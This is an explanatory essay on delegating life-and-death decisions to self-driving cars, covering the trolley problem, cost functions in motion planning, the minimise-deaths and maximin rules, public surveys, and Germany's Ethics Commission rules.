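# Delegating life-and-death decisions to AI, and whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash

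## What it means to hand a life-and-death decision to a machine

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, uses software to do all the driving for at least part of a journey, with no human supervising. Some of these cars will crash, and in some crashes the software may influence who gets hurt. The crash-priority problem is the question of whom the car should protect when it cannot protect everyone. It is the best-known example of a broader question about how machines should make life-and-death decisions and whether some of those decisions should stay with people.

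The usual illustration comes from the Moral Machine, a website where volunteers judged imaginary crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported their answers. *SimBench* (2025) reprints one of the cases in a test of how well language models imitate human survey answers. In it, a self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches a pedestrian crossing. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on the crossing. If it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier and kills its passengers, a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. Other cases change the details. In one from *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), the three pedestrians are crossing against a "do not cross" signal, so the volunteer must also decide whether breaking a traffic rule weakens a person's claim to protection.

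### The trolley problem

Crash cases of this kind derive from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that ask when it is permissible to cause one death to prevent several. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the first in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) to test a doctrine that Catholic writers used in arguments about abortion. The doctrine holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause a harm as a side effect, even when it would be wrong to intend that harm as a goal or as a means to one.

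Foot compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram must choose between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one, and whoever is on the track he picks will die. In the second, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each case trades one life for five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled by the judge. Double effect explains the difference. The judge needs the innocent man to die in order to save the hostages, but the driver would have no reason to kill the workman if he found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived.

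Foot thought the explanation based on double effect was wrong. She proposed that people have a negative duty not to injure others and a positive duty to help them, and that the negative duty is generally stricter. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man in order to help others. To test the two explanations against each other, Foot imagined a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The hospital would not intend the sixth patient's death, so double effect gives no reason to object. Foot thought the hospital still should not make the gas, and she concluded that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm plays only a minor part in such judgements.

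The version most people know, with a person standing at a switch, comes from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, not from Foot. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) restates Foot's view in terms of killing and letting die: killing one is worse than letting five die, and killing five is worse than killing one. In Thomson's version, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track where one workman stands. Throwing the switch would kill him, while doing nothing would only let five others die, so on the restated view the passer-by must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the passer-by may throw it. Yet she also thought that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs to five dying patients, and that a person on a footbridge may not push a fat man onto the track to stop the trolley. Everyone she asked about these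 last two cases agreed, though she was reporting conversations, not a survey.

Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays that shares Thomson's title, stresses that the problem is to explain why people judge two cases differently when the deaths are the same, not to settle a single tragic choice. One natural answer is that the surgeon uses his victim as a tool. Thomson tested this by asking whether the rescue would still work if the one person had vanished beforehand. It would at the switch, but not in the operating theatre. She then imagined a side track that loops back to the five, so that only the workman's body stops the trolley. The passer-by now needs him, yet Thomson still thought the passer-by could throw the switch. Her own answer was that the passer-by redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, and that turning a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's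 rights, whereas pushing a man off a bridge does. Thomson admitted that she could not see clearly why morality should contain this exemption. According to Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, by 2008 she had despaired of a solution and decided that turning the trolley onto the one was wrong after all.

This literature does not settle the brake-failure case. The car is closer to Foot's driver than to Thomson's passer-by, since the car itself will hit somebody. Holding its course does not count as merely letting people die, because, as Thomson observed, a driver who does nothing still drives his trolley into the five. Foot says such a driver should do the least injury, but here three people die either way. Neither option uses anyone as a means, because the barrier would stop the car even if the seats were empty. The remaining differences are the people's ages and whether they are riding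 in the car or walking in front of it. Foot came near the second difference only in passing, when she allowed that it may matter whether a victim was uninvolved in the threatened disaster.

### A choice made in advance

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it choose and carry out an action without a person approving that particular action. A passenger in a self-driving car delegates every turn, including any the car makes just before a collision. A driver who follows a navigation app is not delegating in this sense, because she still makes each turn herself.

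The people who shape a car's behaviour have months or years to decide, with test results and legal advice to hand, whereas the tram driver has seconds. Heather Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's view that designers who have time to get it right bear more responsibility for bad outcomes. An engineering team can't cite panic, which may excuse a human driver who swerves the wrong way.

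The decision-maker is also a company, and it chooses a policy. Roff cites the legal scholar Barbara Fried's list of what trolley cases assume: certain outcomes, an individual who acts, identifiable victims close by, and a decision that happens once. Few of these assumptions hold for a software release. When engineers approve it, nobody knows who will be on which crossing, and the same code may run in thousands of cars. Azim Shariff, one of the Moral Machine researchers, described the result to Inside Science as the "statistical trolley problem". A car's exact position on the road will almost never look like an ethical dilemma, but over millions of such situations either more cyclists or more passengers will die. Human drivers make these trade-offs too. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes each rolling stop at a junction as, statistically, a decision to kill some fraction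 of a person. But human habits vary from driver to driver and mostly go unrecorded, whereas a company can inspect how its cars drive and change it everywhere at once.

The company may also have helped to create the danger, since its brakes failed. Thomson described a similar case, in which a surgeon has carelessly given five patients a chemical that destroys their organs, so that if they die he will have killed them. She thought he still may not cut up the healthy visitor to save them. On that reasoning, a manufacturer's fault for the danger would not by itself entitle it to shift the danger onto somebody else.

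Finally, the behaviour may come from training rather than from a rule that a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, engineers define a numerical reward, and the system adjusts its behaviour over many trials to collect more of it. The trials include failures. Roff mentions a research drone at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to navigate by crashing more than 11,500 times. Nobody will let cars learn about dilemmas that way on public roads. Engineers could simulate trolley-like cases hundreds or thousands of times, Roff says, but they would first have to specify which outcome counts as right, and "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Training also cannot guarantee what the car will do in a situation unlike any it has encountered. This is one source of the worry about a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

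### Where the software weighs harm

In outline, driving software works in stages. The first is perception, which uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), a study from Széchenyi István University in Hungary, describes how the software combines these data and uses trained neural networks to detect pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles. The prediction stage then estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds. Next, the motion planner compares possible paths for the car, scores each with a formula called the cost function, and picks the path with the lowest score. The car follows that path for a moment, then the software repeats the cycle with new sensor data. Some designs merge several stages into one trained network, but the network still has to favour some paths over others.

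Roff expects such cars to rely on a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The model has a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions. The car cannot observe the true state, because its sensors have limited range, objects hide one another, and the scene has changed by the time the computer has processed a reading. It therefore keeps a belief *b*, a probability for each state, and a policy that maps beliefs to actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

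V(*b*) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. So the car makes a long series of choices under uncertainty, where the trolley cases stipulate a single choice with known results. Foot had seen this gap herself: in real life, she wrote, it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die.

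These stages involve a value judgement even if none of them contains anything an engineer would call an ethics module. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road, and the planner picks the path with the lowest expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. In this invented example, passing close exposes the cyclist to 6 units of expected harm and the passengers to 1. Passing wide, nearer the oncoming traffic, exposes the cyclist to 2 and the passengers to 4. If the formula counts everyone's harm equally, the wide path scores 6 and the close path 7, so the car passes wide. If it counts harm to passengers double, the wide path scores 10 and the close path 8, so the car passes close. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the passengers' harm, and weighting it the same as the cyclist's is also a value judgement.

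Engineers still make judgements about harm when they leave it out of the formula. A rule for how many metres to leave beside a bicycle settles the same trade-off. If the formula includes terms for delay and risk, their relative weights determine how much danger the car will accept to save a minute. Roff cites a system by Cunningham and colleagues for overtaking and merging that factored in how quickly the car would reach its goal and the rider's comfort. Engineers must also decide how confident the perception software has to be that a shape is a person before the car brakes hard. Too low a threshold causes needless emergency stops in front of following traffic, while too high a threshold causes the car to miss pedestrians. A system that learns by copying human drivers will adopt whatever margins those drivers left.

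*According to Whose Morals?* raises a serious objection to coding ethics: human moral judgement is vague and depends on context, so nobody can translate it into a formal specification. That may well be true of morality as a whole, but the designer still has to choose how the car ranks possible paths, because a planner needs some ranking whether or not a moral theory supports it. Roff, who considers the trolley problem a red herring for self-driving cars, reaches a similar position. She argues that it would be absurd to treat the car as having a moral duty not to kill, but it is reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

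### Turner's two questions

Lawyers have approached the same shift as a question of liability. Jacob Turner, a London barrister who wrote the book *Robot Rules*, begins his 2020 legal magazine essay *Are there any decisions which AI should never take?* by contrasting two kinds of machine behaviour. His example of ordinary programmed behaviour is Quoine v B2C2, a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades in the Singapore International Commercial Court. The judge said of the trading programs that "they do and only do what they have been programmed to do", and compared them to a robot on a car assembly line and to a kitchen blender. Turner says the Court of Appeal upheld these observations in February 2020.

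Turner's example of independent behaviour is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game baffled those watching, and even its programmers thought it must be a mistake. Hours later it proved to be the winning move. Turner concludes that AlphaGo had devised a strategy no human had ever considered.

The contrast is useful, though Turner draws it a little too sharply. The Singapore judge called the trading programs deterministic, but a trained network can also give the same output every time for the same input. The difference is that no person wrote the network's rule for turning inputs into outputs, or can easily foresee what that rule will produce. AlphaGo's independence was also limited. People had set its goal, which was to win at Go, and were surprised by how it pursued that goal. A self-driving car can similarly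 surprise its makers while following a cost function they approved.

Turner argues that AI's independent behaviour exposes a gap in the law. Existing laws generally govern human choices, so they work poorly when a system causes harm through a choice that neither its user nor its programmer predicted. He asks who should be liable if a self-driving car crashes or an autonomous surgical robot operates badly, and by what standard courts should judge the machine. Negligence law allows for human limits by holding people to the standard of a "reasonable" person, not a perfect one. Turner doubts whether the same allowance suits a system that is demonstrably more accurate than a human but still makes mistakes.

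Turner then divides the ethics of AI into two questions: how AI should take difficult decisions, and whether there are any decisions it should never take. A cost function can help only with the first, however carefully its makers set the weights, because writing one presupposes that the machine may choose. Turner spends most of the rest of his essay on the first question too, discussing representative data, detailed checklists in place of vague principles, ways of explaining a system's output, and the laws he expected governments to pass. The second question gave him his title, but he names no decision that a machine should never take and offers no test for finding one.

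## The view that the car should minimise deaths or protect the worst-off person

Turner first asked how a machine should make a difficult decision. The simplest answer for a self-driving car is to pick the manoeuvre with the fewest expected deaths, calculated by adding up everyone's chances of dying. If one path puts one person at a 50 per cent risk of death and the other puts four people at a 20 per cent risk each, the car takes the first, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed that the car should instead protect whoever would be worst off. Under his rule, it would take the second path, because nobody on it faces a risk above 20 per cent. Both rules count a passenger's life the same as a pedestrian's, and both can require the car to kill its own passenger.

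### The case for the fewest deaths

The basic argument for minimising deaths is that each person's death matters as much as anyone else's, so two deaths are worse than one, and a manufacturer whose cars let more people die than necessary owes the extra victims an explanation. Writers often call this rule utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. But someone can accept the rule for crashes and reject the theory elsewhere, for instance in Thomson's transplant case.

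A stronger argument starts from self-interest. Suppose a woman must choose the rule for all self-driving cars without knowing whether she will be a passenger or a pedestrian. If a crash endangers *n* people, whose chances of dying are p₁ to pₙ, and she is equally likely to be any of them, her own chance of dying is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / *n*.

This is the number of expected deaths divided by *n*. Since *n* is the same for every manoeuvre, the car that minimises expected deaths also gives her the best chance of living. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning to defend a form of utilitarianism, and psychologists have since turned it into a survey question. *Moral Decision Making* quotes a scenario by Huang and colleagues in which participants learn that they have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law makes the car swerve, and a 9 in 10 chance if the law makes it stay on course. Given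 those odds, even a purely selfish person would want the car to swerve.

The argument suits software well, because engineers choose the rule before anyone knows who will be in the crash. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues similarly, about whether to introduce self-driving cars at all, that whether a safety feature is in someone's interest depends on how it changes her risk, not on whether she later gets hurt. A man who advises a friend to fly because flying is safer has given good advice even if the plane crashes. Likewise, a rule that minimises deaths may have made a pedestrian safer all her life, even if she dies because a car followed it.

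The argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in every position in a crash. A motorcyclist who never rides in a car isn't, and a rule that lowers the average risk could still raise his. Defenders can reply that the person choosing the rule shouldn't know what kind of road user she is. That restores the equal odds, but the argument then shows only that an impartial person would choose the rule, not that the rule benefits every actual road user.

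### Leben's alternative

Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, also asks what people would choose if they did not know their own position. He takes the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people agreeing on principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that many people regard the resulting choice as fair because nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option in which the worst-off person fares best.

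Harsanyi and Rawls reached different rules because they disagreed about what the veil hides. Harsanyi's chooser knows how many people will end up in each position, so she can work out her odds. Leben follows Rawls and hides the numbers, so his chooser knows that somebody will hit the wall, but not whether that is one person in a thousand or nearly everyone. Leben argues that since she can't calculate her odds, the self-interested choice is to make the worst position as good as possible. He hides the numbers because a chooser who knew that only one person in fifty was paralysed could discount that person's interests as a 2 per cent risk, whereas the veil is supposed to make everyone's interests identical.

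Leben's second reason concerns cooperation. He thinks morality evolved to make self-interested creatures cooperate, and he judges moral theories by how well they do it. He tests them on problems from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating the other, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A rule that adds up benefits favours cooperation in the ordinary version of the game, but not in versions where the cheat gains more than his victim loses. Maximin still favours cooperation there, because only the victim's outcome counts.

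Neither reason is conclusive. Engineers can estimate how many people are in each position, and a rule that ignores the estimate discards information about how many will die. Cooperation games offer every player a gain and crashes do not, so success in those games supports a crash rule only indirectly. Rawls was also choosing principles for a whole society, while Leben applies maximin to single decisions. Improving the worst outcome in each crash may not help the people who face the most danger on the roads overall.

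Leben's rule has the advantage of being precise enough to program. For a car it works as follows:

1. For each path the car could take, estimate every affected person's chance of survival. Leben would base the estimate on the speed and angle of impact, the protection the person has, and the person's size and age, using data from past crashes.
2. Find the lowest chance of survival on each path.
3. Choose the path where that lowest chance is highest.
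4. If paths tie, cross out one instance of the tied value on each of them and compare the next lowest.
5. If no values are left to compare, choose at random.

Age enters only because it helps to predict who will survive. Leben excludes occupation, race, religion and other social facts altogether.

The fourth step, which turns maximin into a rule called leximin, departs from Leben's earlier view. He used to cross out every instance of a tied value. In a choice between one certain death and five, that erased all the deaths and left the car to choose at random. He now crosses out one death on each side, which leaves four on the path with five, so the car takes the path that kills one person. Leben made the change because the old procedure treated giving three people 1, 2 and 2 units of some benefit as no better than giving them 1, 1 and 2, although the first is better for one person and worse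 for nobody. Under leximin, numbers therefore matter only among people who would fare equally badly.

### One crash under both rules

Suppose a car is skidding towards three people and can make one of two manoeuvres. The invented figures below are each person's chance of dying.

| Manoeuvre | Ana | Ben | Carla | Expected deaths | Lowest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
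| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A car that minimises deaths picks A. Its makers must justify to Ana a 90 per cent chance of death when B would have cut her risk by more than half. They can answer that B puts two more people in serious danger, and that in a thousand such crashes A would kill about 900 people and B about 1,200. Anyone equally likely to be Ana, Ben or Carla has a 30 per cent chance of dying under A and a 40 per cent chance under B. This answer is good if different kinds of people end up in Ana's position from one crash to the next, but much less persuasive if they are nearly always motorcyclists.

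A car that follows maximin picks B, and its makers must justify the 300 additional deaths. They can say that nobody has to accept near-certain death to keep others perfectly safe. They can also say that B is more likely to end with no deaths. If the three risks are independent, everyone survives B with a probability of 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for A. But B also has a 35 per cent chance of killing at least two people, which cannot happen under A. Leben expects his rule to produce more collisions than the utilitarian one but perhaps fewer fatal collisions, and he proposes testing this with simulations of millions of encounters. In this example, B is fatal less often than A, which fits his prediction about fatal collisions, but it kills more people on average.

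Maximin can lead to far more deaths. If one manoeuvre puts one person out of a hundred at a 90 per cent risk of death and spares the rest, and another puts all hundred at 89 per cent, a car following maximin chooses the second. It accepts 89 expected deaths instead of 0.9 to lower one person's risk by one percentage point.

A less extreme case appears in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post that summarises the paper in which Leben first proposed the rule. If the car brakes and hits four pedestrians, each has a 5 per cent chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 1 per cent chance. Anyone the car does not hit has a 99 per cent chance. Maximin makes the car hit the pedestrians, with about 3.8 expected deaths, rather than the wall, with about 1.0. If the 5 and 1 per cent figures were swapped, the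 car would hit the wall. A car's estimates of survival are unlikely to be accurate to within four percentage points, so an error in them could make it hit the four pedestrians instead of the wall.

Leben replies that the result seems less strange to someone who doesn't know which of the five people she will be, and that every moral rule, if followed consistently, sometimes gives counterintuitive results. The second point is true, but the counterintuitive results are much worse for some rules than for others.

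### What people approve of and what they would buy

Customers may refuse the right rule, whichever it is. The main evidence comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), which *Science* published in 2016. They ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015. They paid each participant 25 cents and excluded those who failed a simple attention check, typically about a tenth of the sample.

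In the first survey, of 182 people, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer was 85. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

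The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some versions with a relative. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 19 out of 100 for the one that minimised casualties and 50 for the one that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

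This is a social dilemma, in which each person is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off. Everyone is safer if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer is even safer if her car protects her while everyone else's minimises deaths. If buyers can choose, most will choose protection, and manufacturers have noticed this. Leben recounts that in 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should save "the one in the car". The *Daily Mail* then reported that the company's cars would run over a child to spare their passengers.

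Governments usually solve such dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory, as they do with childhood vaccination. The last two surveys suggest that people would resist such a law for self-driving cars. Among 376 participants in the fifth, average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, and the median was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. Because these are ratings rather than shares of buyers, they don't show how much sales would fall.

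Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and that the minimise-deaths rule would prevent 10 more each year. If the law delayed the cars by one year, the rule would take a century to prevent as many deaths as the delay had caused. This calculation depends on the cars being much safer than human drivers, a premise already common among ethicists when Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) described it as widely agreed. It also depends on survey answers predicting what people will do. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that they had measured opinion on a very new public issue, and that opinion might change. They also asked about buying a car, which is a different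 decision from hailing a driverless taxi for a ten-minute ride.

Later research supports the first half of their finding better than the second. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues asked people to judge crashes from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Those who took the passenger's view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still favoured sacrificing the passenger. The study measured moral judgement, so it doesn't show which cars people would buy.

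Other researchers suspect that the survey questions partly explain the gap between approving of these cars and buying them. A commentary also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* objects that the surveys gave participants only partial information and asked how willing they were to have such a car themselves, but included no equivalent question about other people buying one. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* reports Martin and colleagues' suggestion that the gap may close if people consider each crash from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's side, though buyers will mostly be thinking as passengers.

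### Whether the car may sacrifice its passenger

One objection to killing the passenger is that the car would be using her as a means, but an empty car would spare the pedestrians equally well by hitting the barrier, or shield a bus queue by blocking a runaway lorry. The objection does show that the minimise-deaths rule needs a limit. Counting deaths alone does not distinguish a swerve from cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs to save several patients, so a defender must either accept both or restrict the rule to cases where nobody's body is used to save others.

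In a talk published by the University of Oxford, the British philosopher John Harris attacked the Moral Machine for inviting the public to consider running people over to save a car's occupants. In a version of the barrier case where three elderly people cross against the signal, he called it a "no brainer" that a human driver must hit the barrier and trust the airbags and crumple zones. He argued that drivers aren't entitled to shift their own danger onto people outside the car, and that a driverless car should also hit the barrier. Harris named this principle after Captain Oates, the Antarctic explorer who walked out into a blizzard to give his companions a better chance of survival.

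Harris found support in *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the 1884 case of two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy to stay alive. The court held that necessity was no defence to murder, and the men's death sentences were commuted to six months in prison. The comparison is imperfect because the sailors killed the boy deliberately and needed his body, whereas a driver who swerves to avoid a wall needs nothing from the pedestrian he hits.

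His point about airbags matters more in practice, because the Moral Machine assumed that the passengers would die. Suppose a passenger has a 30 per cent chance of dying if the car hits the barrier, and a pedestrian has an 80 per cent chance of dying if the car hits them. With one or two passengers and one pedestrian, Harris's principle, maximin and the minimise-deaths rule all send the car into the barrier. With three passengers, the expected deaths at the barrier rise to 0.9, so a car that minimises deaths hits the pedestrian, while maximin and Harris's principle still favour the barrier. Leben and Harris would disagree only if the passengers were more likely to die than the pedestrian, as in the example with the wall.

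Passengers have a good reply to Harris. Under his principle, a driver who saves himself at someone else's expense acts wrongly, but a child in the back of a driverless taxi isn't driving and may not have chosen the trip. Her being in the car puts others in some danger, but hardly enough to make her life count for nothing against the slightest risk to a pedestrian. The principle also gives no guidance when the car can only choose which bystander to hit. Harris admitted that few people would want to ride in a car that followed it, adding that "perhaps that's for the best", but if the cars are safer than human drivers, people will die because others refused to buy them.

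### Whether the numbers should count

The American philosopher John Taurek denied that saving more people is better in itself. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to give each person the same 50 per cent chance. He argued that each of the six stands to lose only their own life, and nobody suffers the loss of five. He thought that adding the deaths together treats people like objects whose value can be summed.

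The usual reply starts with one person on each side, where a coin toss seems fair. If a second person then joins one side and the rescuer still flips a coin, the newcomer has made no difference to the decision. Leben cites a similar argument by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, that such a person could fairly complain that her life had been discounted. Taurek could answer that she had the same chance as everyone else. Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, points out that "save the greater number" concerns what the rescuer should finally do, while the coin toss is partly a principle about how she should decide.

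Some philosophers want a lottery that gives larger groups better odds. Bradley mentions Jens Timmermann as a defender of one version and Iwao Hirose as an opponent. In Taurek's case, a weighted lottery could save the five with a probability of 5/6 and the one with 1/6. Someone equally likely to be any of the six would then have about a 28 per cent chance of dying. A coin toss would raise that to 50 per cent, and always saving the five would lower it to 17 per cent.

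These odds are a strong argument against lotteries for cars, because carmakers choose a policy rather than a single rescue. Taurek himself allowed that a public rescue service might have to save the larger group if the people it served had accepted that policy beforehand, when it improved everyone's chances. A lottery remains attractive where the people at risk never had equal prospects. In the example with Ana, tossing a coin between A and B would lower her risk of death from 90 to 65 per cent, but it would raise Ben's and Carla's from 0 to 20 per cent each and add 0.15 expected deaths overall.

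### The helmeted motorcyclist

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. Because she is more likely to survive, both minimising deaths and maximin would have the car hit her, which penalises her for being careful. For the same reason, the car would hit vehicles with good safety ratings rather than less safe ones. The physicist Sean Carroll described a version involving cyclists at the start of a podcast interview with Leben, and remarked that punishing someone for wearing a helmet "doesn't seem right".

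If a car is programmed to hit the rider more likely to survive, wearing a helmet can raise a motorcyclist's risk of dying. Leben quotes a *Slate* article by Jesse Kirkpatrick, a motorcyclist, which cites an official estimate that helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 per cent. Suppose the car must hit one of two riders, and the one it hits has a 50 per cent chance of dying without a helmet or a 30 per cent chance with one. If neither wears a helmet, the car chooses at random and each has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If only one wears a helmet, the car will certainly hit her, so her chance of dying rises to 30 per cent and the other rider's falls to zero.

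Kirkpatrick worried that riders would leave their helmets at home. Leben calls this silly, and he is surely right about the incentives. He points out that a rider is vastly more likely to have an ordinary crash, where the helmet helps, than to be in a dilemma of this kind. Wearing a seat belt is likewise sensible, even though seat belts occasionally kill people.

Leben's reply to the charge of unfairness is less convincing. He says that the car does not "target" or "punish" anyone, since its program aims only at the best outcome for the worst-off person. He also says that if people behind the veil would choose leximin, its results are fair by definition. But the helmeted rider can object, without accusing anyone of malice, that the makers could foresee that their formula would move the danger from people who took no precautions to people who did.

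The makers could address that complaint by having the planner ignore helmets and safety ratings. The car would then choose between the two riders at random, raising expected deaths per crash from 0.3 to 0.4, or one extra death in every ten such crashes on average. Whether the fairer rule is worth those deaths depends on how much unfairness a rule may impose to save lives, which neither formula specifies.

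## The view that the car must follow the law and never rank people

Under both the minimise-deaths rule and maximin, the car compares the people in a crash and then chooses who will bear the danger. Most German legal scholars object to comparisons that trade some lives for others, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023). They think a car should obey traffic law, try to stop when something goes wrong, and never treat one person's life as worth more than another's. Germany wrote part of this view into law in 2021, after a government commission had studied the question for months.

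### The German Ethics Commission's rules

The German transport minister convened the Ethics Commission in September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out twenty rules. Most concern matters such as liability and data, and one requires manufacturers to design cars that drive defensively so that dilemmas don't arise. Rules 7, 8 and 9 cover the dilemmas that arise anyway.

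Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property. If a car can avoid injuring a person by hitting a dog or a parked van, engineers must program it to do so, as far as the technology allows. The commission knew that damaging property could have serious consequences, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or a citywide blackout. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it now and it should reduce injuries in most cases.

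According to Rule 8, no program for choosing between one human life and another can be ethically unquestionable. The commission pointed out that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but isn't necessarily culpable. A court can look back at the circumstances and excuse the driver. Kirchmair cites a 1951 example from the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, in which a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. But excusing one official doesn't mean that every railway should be instructed to do the same, and the commission held that programmers cannot simply turn such excuses into code.

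Rule 9 has four parts:

- The car must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The argument against ranking people is that a car that steers towards a 70-year-old because the other person is 30 treats the older life as worth less. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2020), a German study of how to regulate these dilemmas, notes that allowing algorithms to decide over life and death could look like official approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

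The commission also worried about the person in the car. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to risk killing the children. In an automated car, a programmer has already made that choice for the driver, and the commission thought this took away the driver's moral self-determination even if the programmer chose correctly. The worry is reasonable for the driver, but the children have no say in either case, and it is hard to see why they should prefer a frightened driver's decision to a programmer's.

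### The hijacked aircraft

The ban on offsetting victims comes from German constitutional law. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 2(2) protects life. In the leading case, the *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a section of the Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it as a weapon against people's lives.

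The judges reasoned that the passengers and crew of a hijacked plane can do nothing to escape. If the state shoots them down to save people on the ground, it uses their deaths as a means of rescuing others and treats them as objects. The court considered several replies and rejected them all:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The judges called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
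- It makes no difference that the passengers may be about to die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however short it will be.
- Passengers do not become part of the weapon, since thinking of them that way is exactly what turns them into objects.
- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may only use means that the constitution allows.

The court also stressed that officials would be deciding in minutes on poor information, perhaps without knowing what was happening on board.

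The court held, however, that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would respect their dignity, because it would hold them responsible for what they chose to do, and they could save themselves by turning back. It still struck down the section for these cases, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The court ruled that parliament may not authorise the killing of innocent people in advance, but left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order to shoot anyway. This is close to the commission's distinction in rule 8 between excusing a driver and programming a car.

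### Whether the rules on numbers are consistent

Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and it can avoid them only by swerving into a sixth. The ban on offsetting appears to forbid the swerve, while programming to reduce the number of injuries appears to require it.

The commission tried to reconcile the two by considering when the decision is made. The people on a hijacked plane are real individuals whom officials could identify, but when engineers write a car's software, nobody knows who the victims will be. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an article from the Technical University of Munich, draws the same contrast. The commission concluded that programming to minimise victims could be compatible with human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms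 a few people but was in their interest too before anyone knew who would be harmed.

This is the self-interest argument for minimising deaths, with a much stricter condition. In an invented example, the program lowers a bus passenger's yearly risk of death from 10 in a million to 6, and a lone cyclist's from 10 to 9, because cars tend to steer towards the smaller group. Both are safer, but not equally. If the cyclist's risk rose to 11, the program would be protecting the bus passenger by endangering him, and the comparison with vaccination would no longer hold. To satisfy the commission, a manufacturer would need separate risk figures for each kind of road user.

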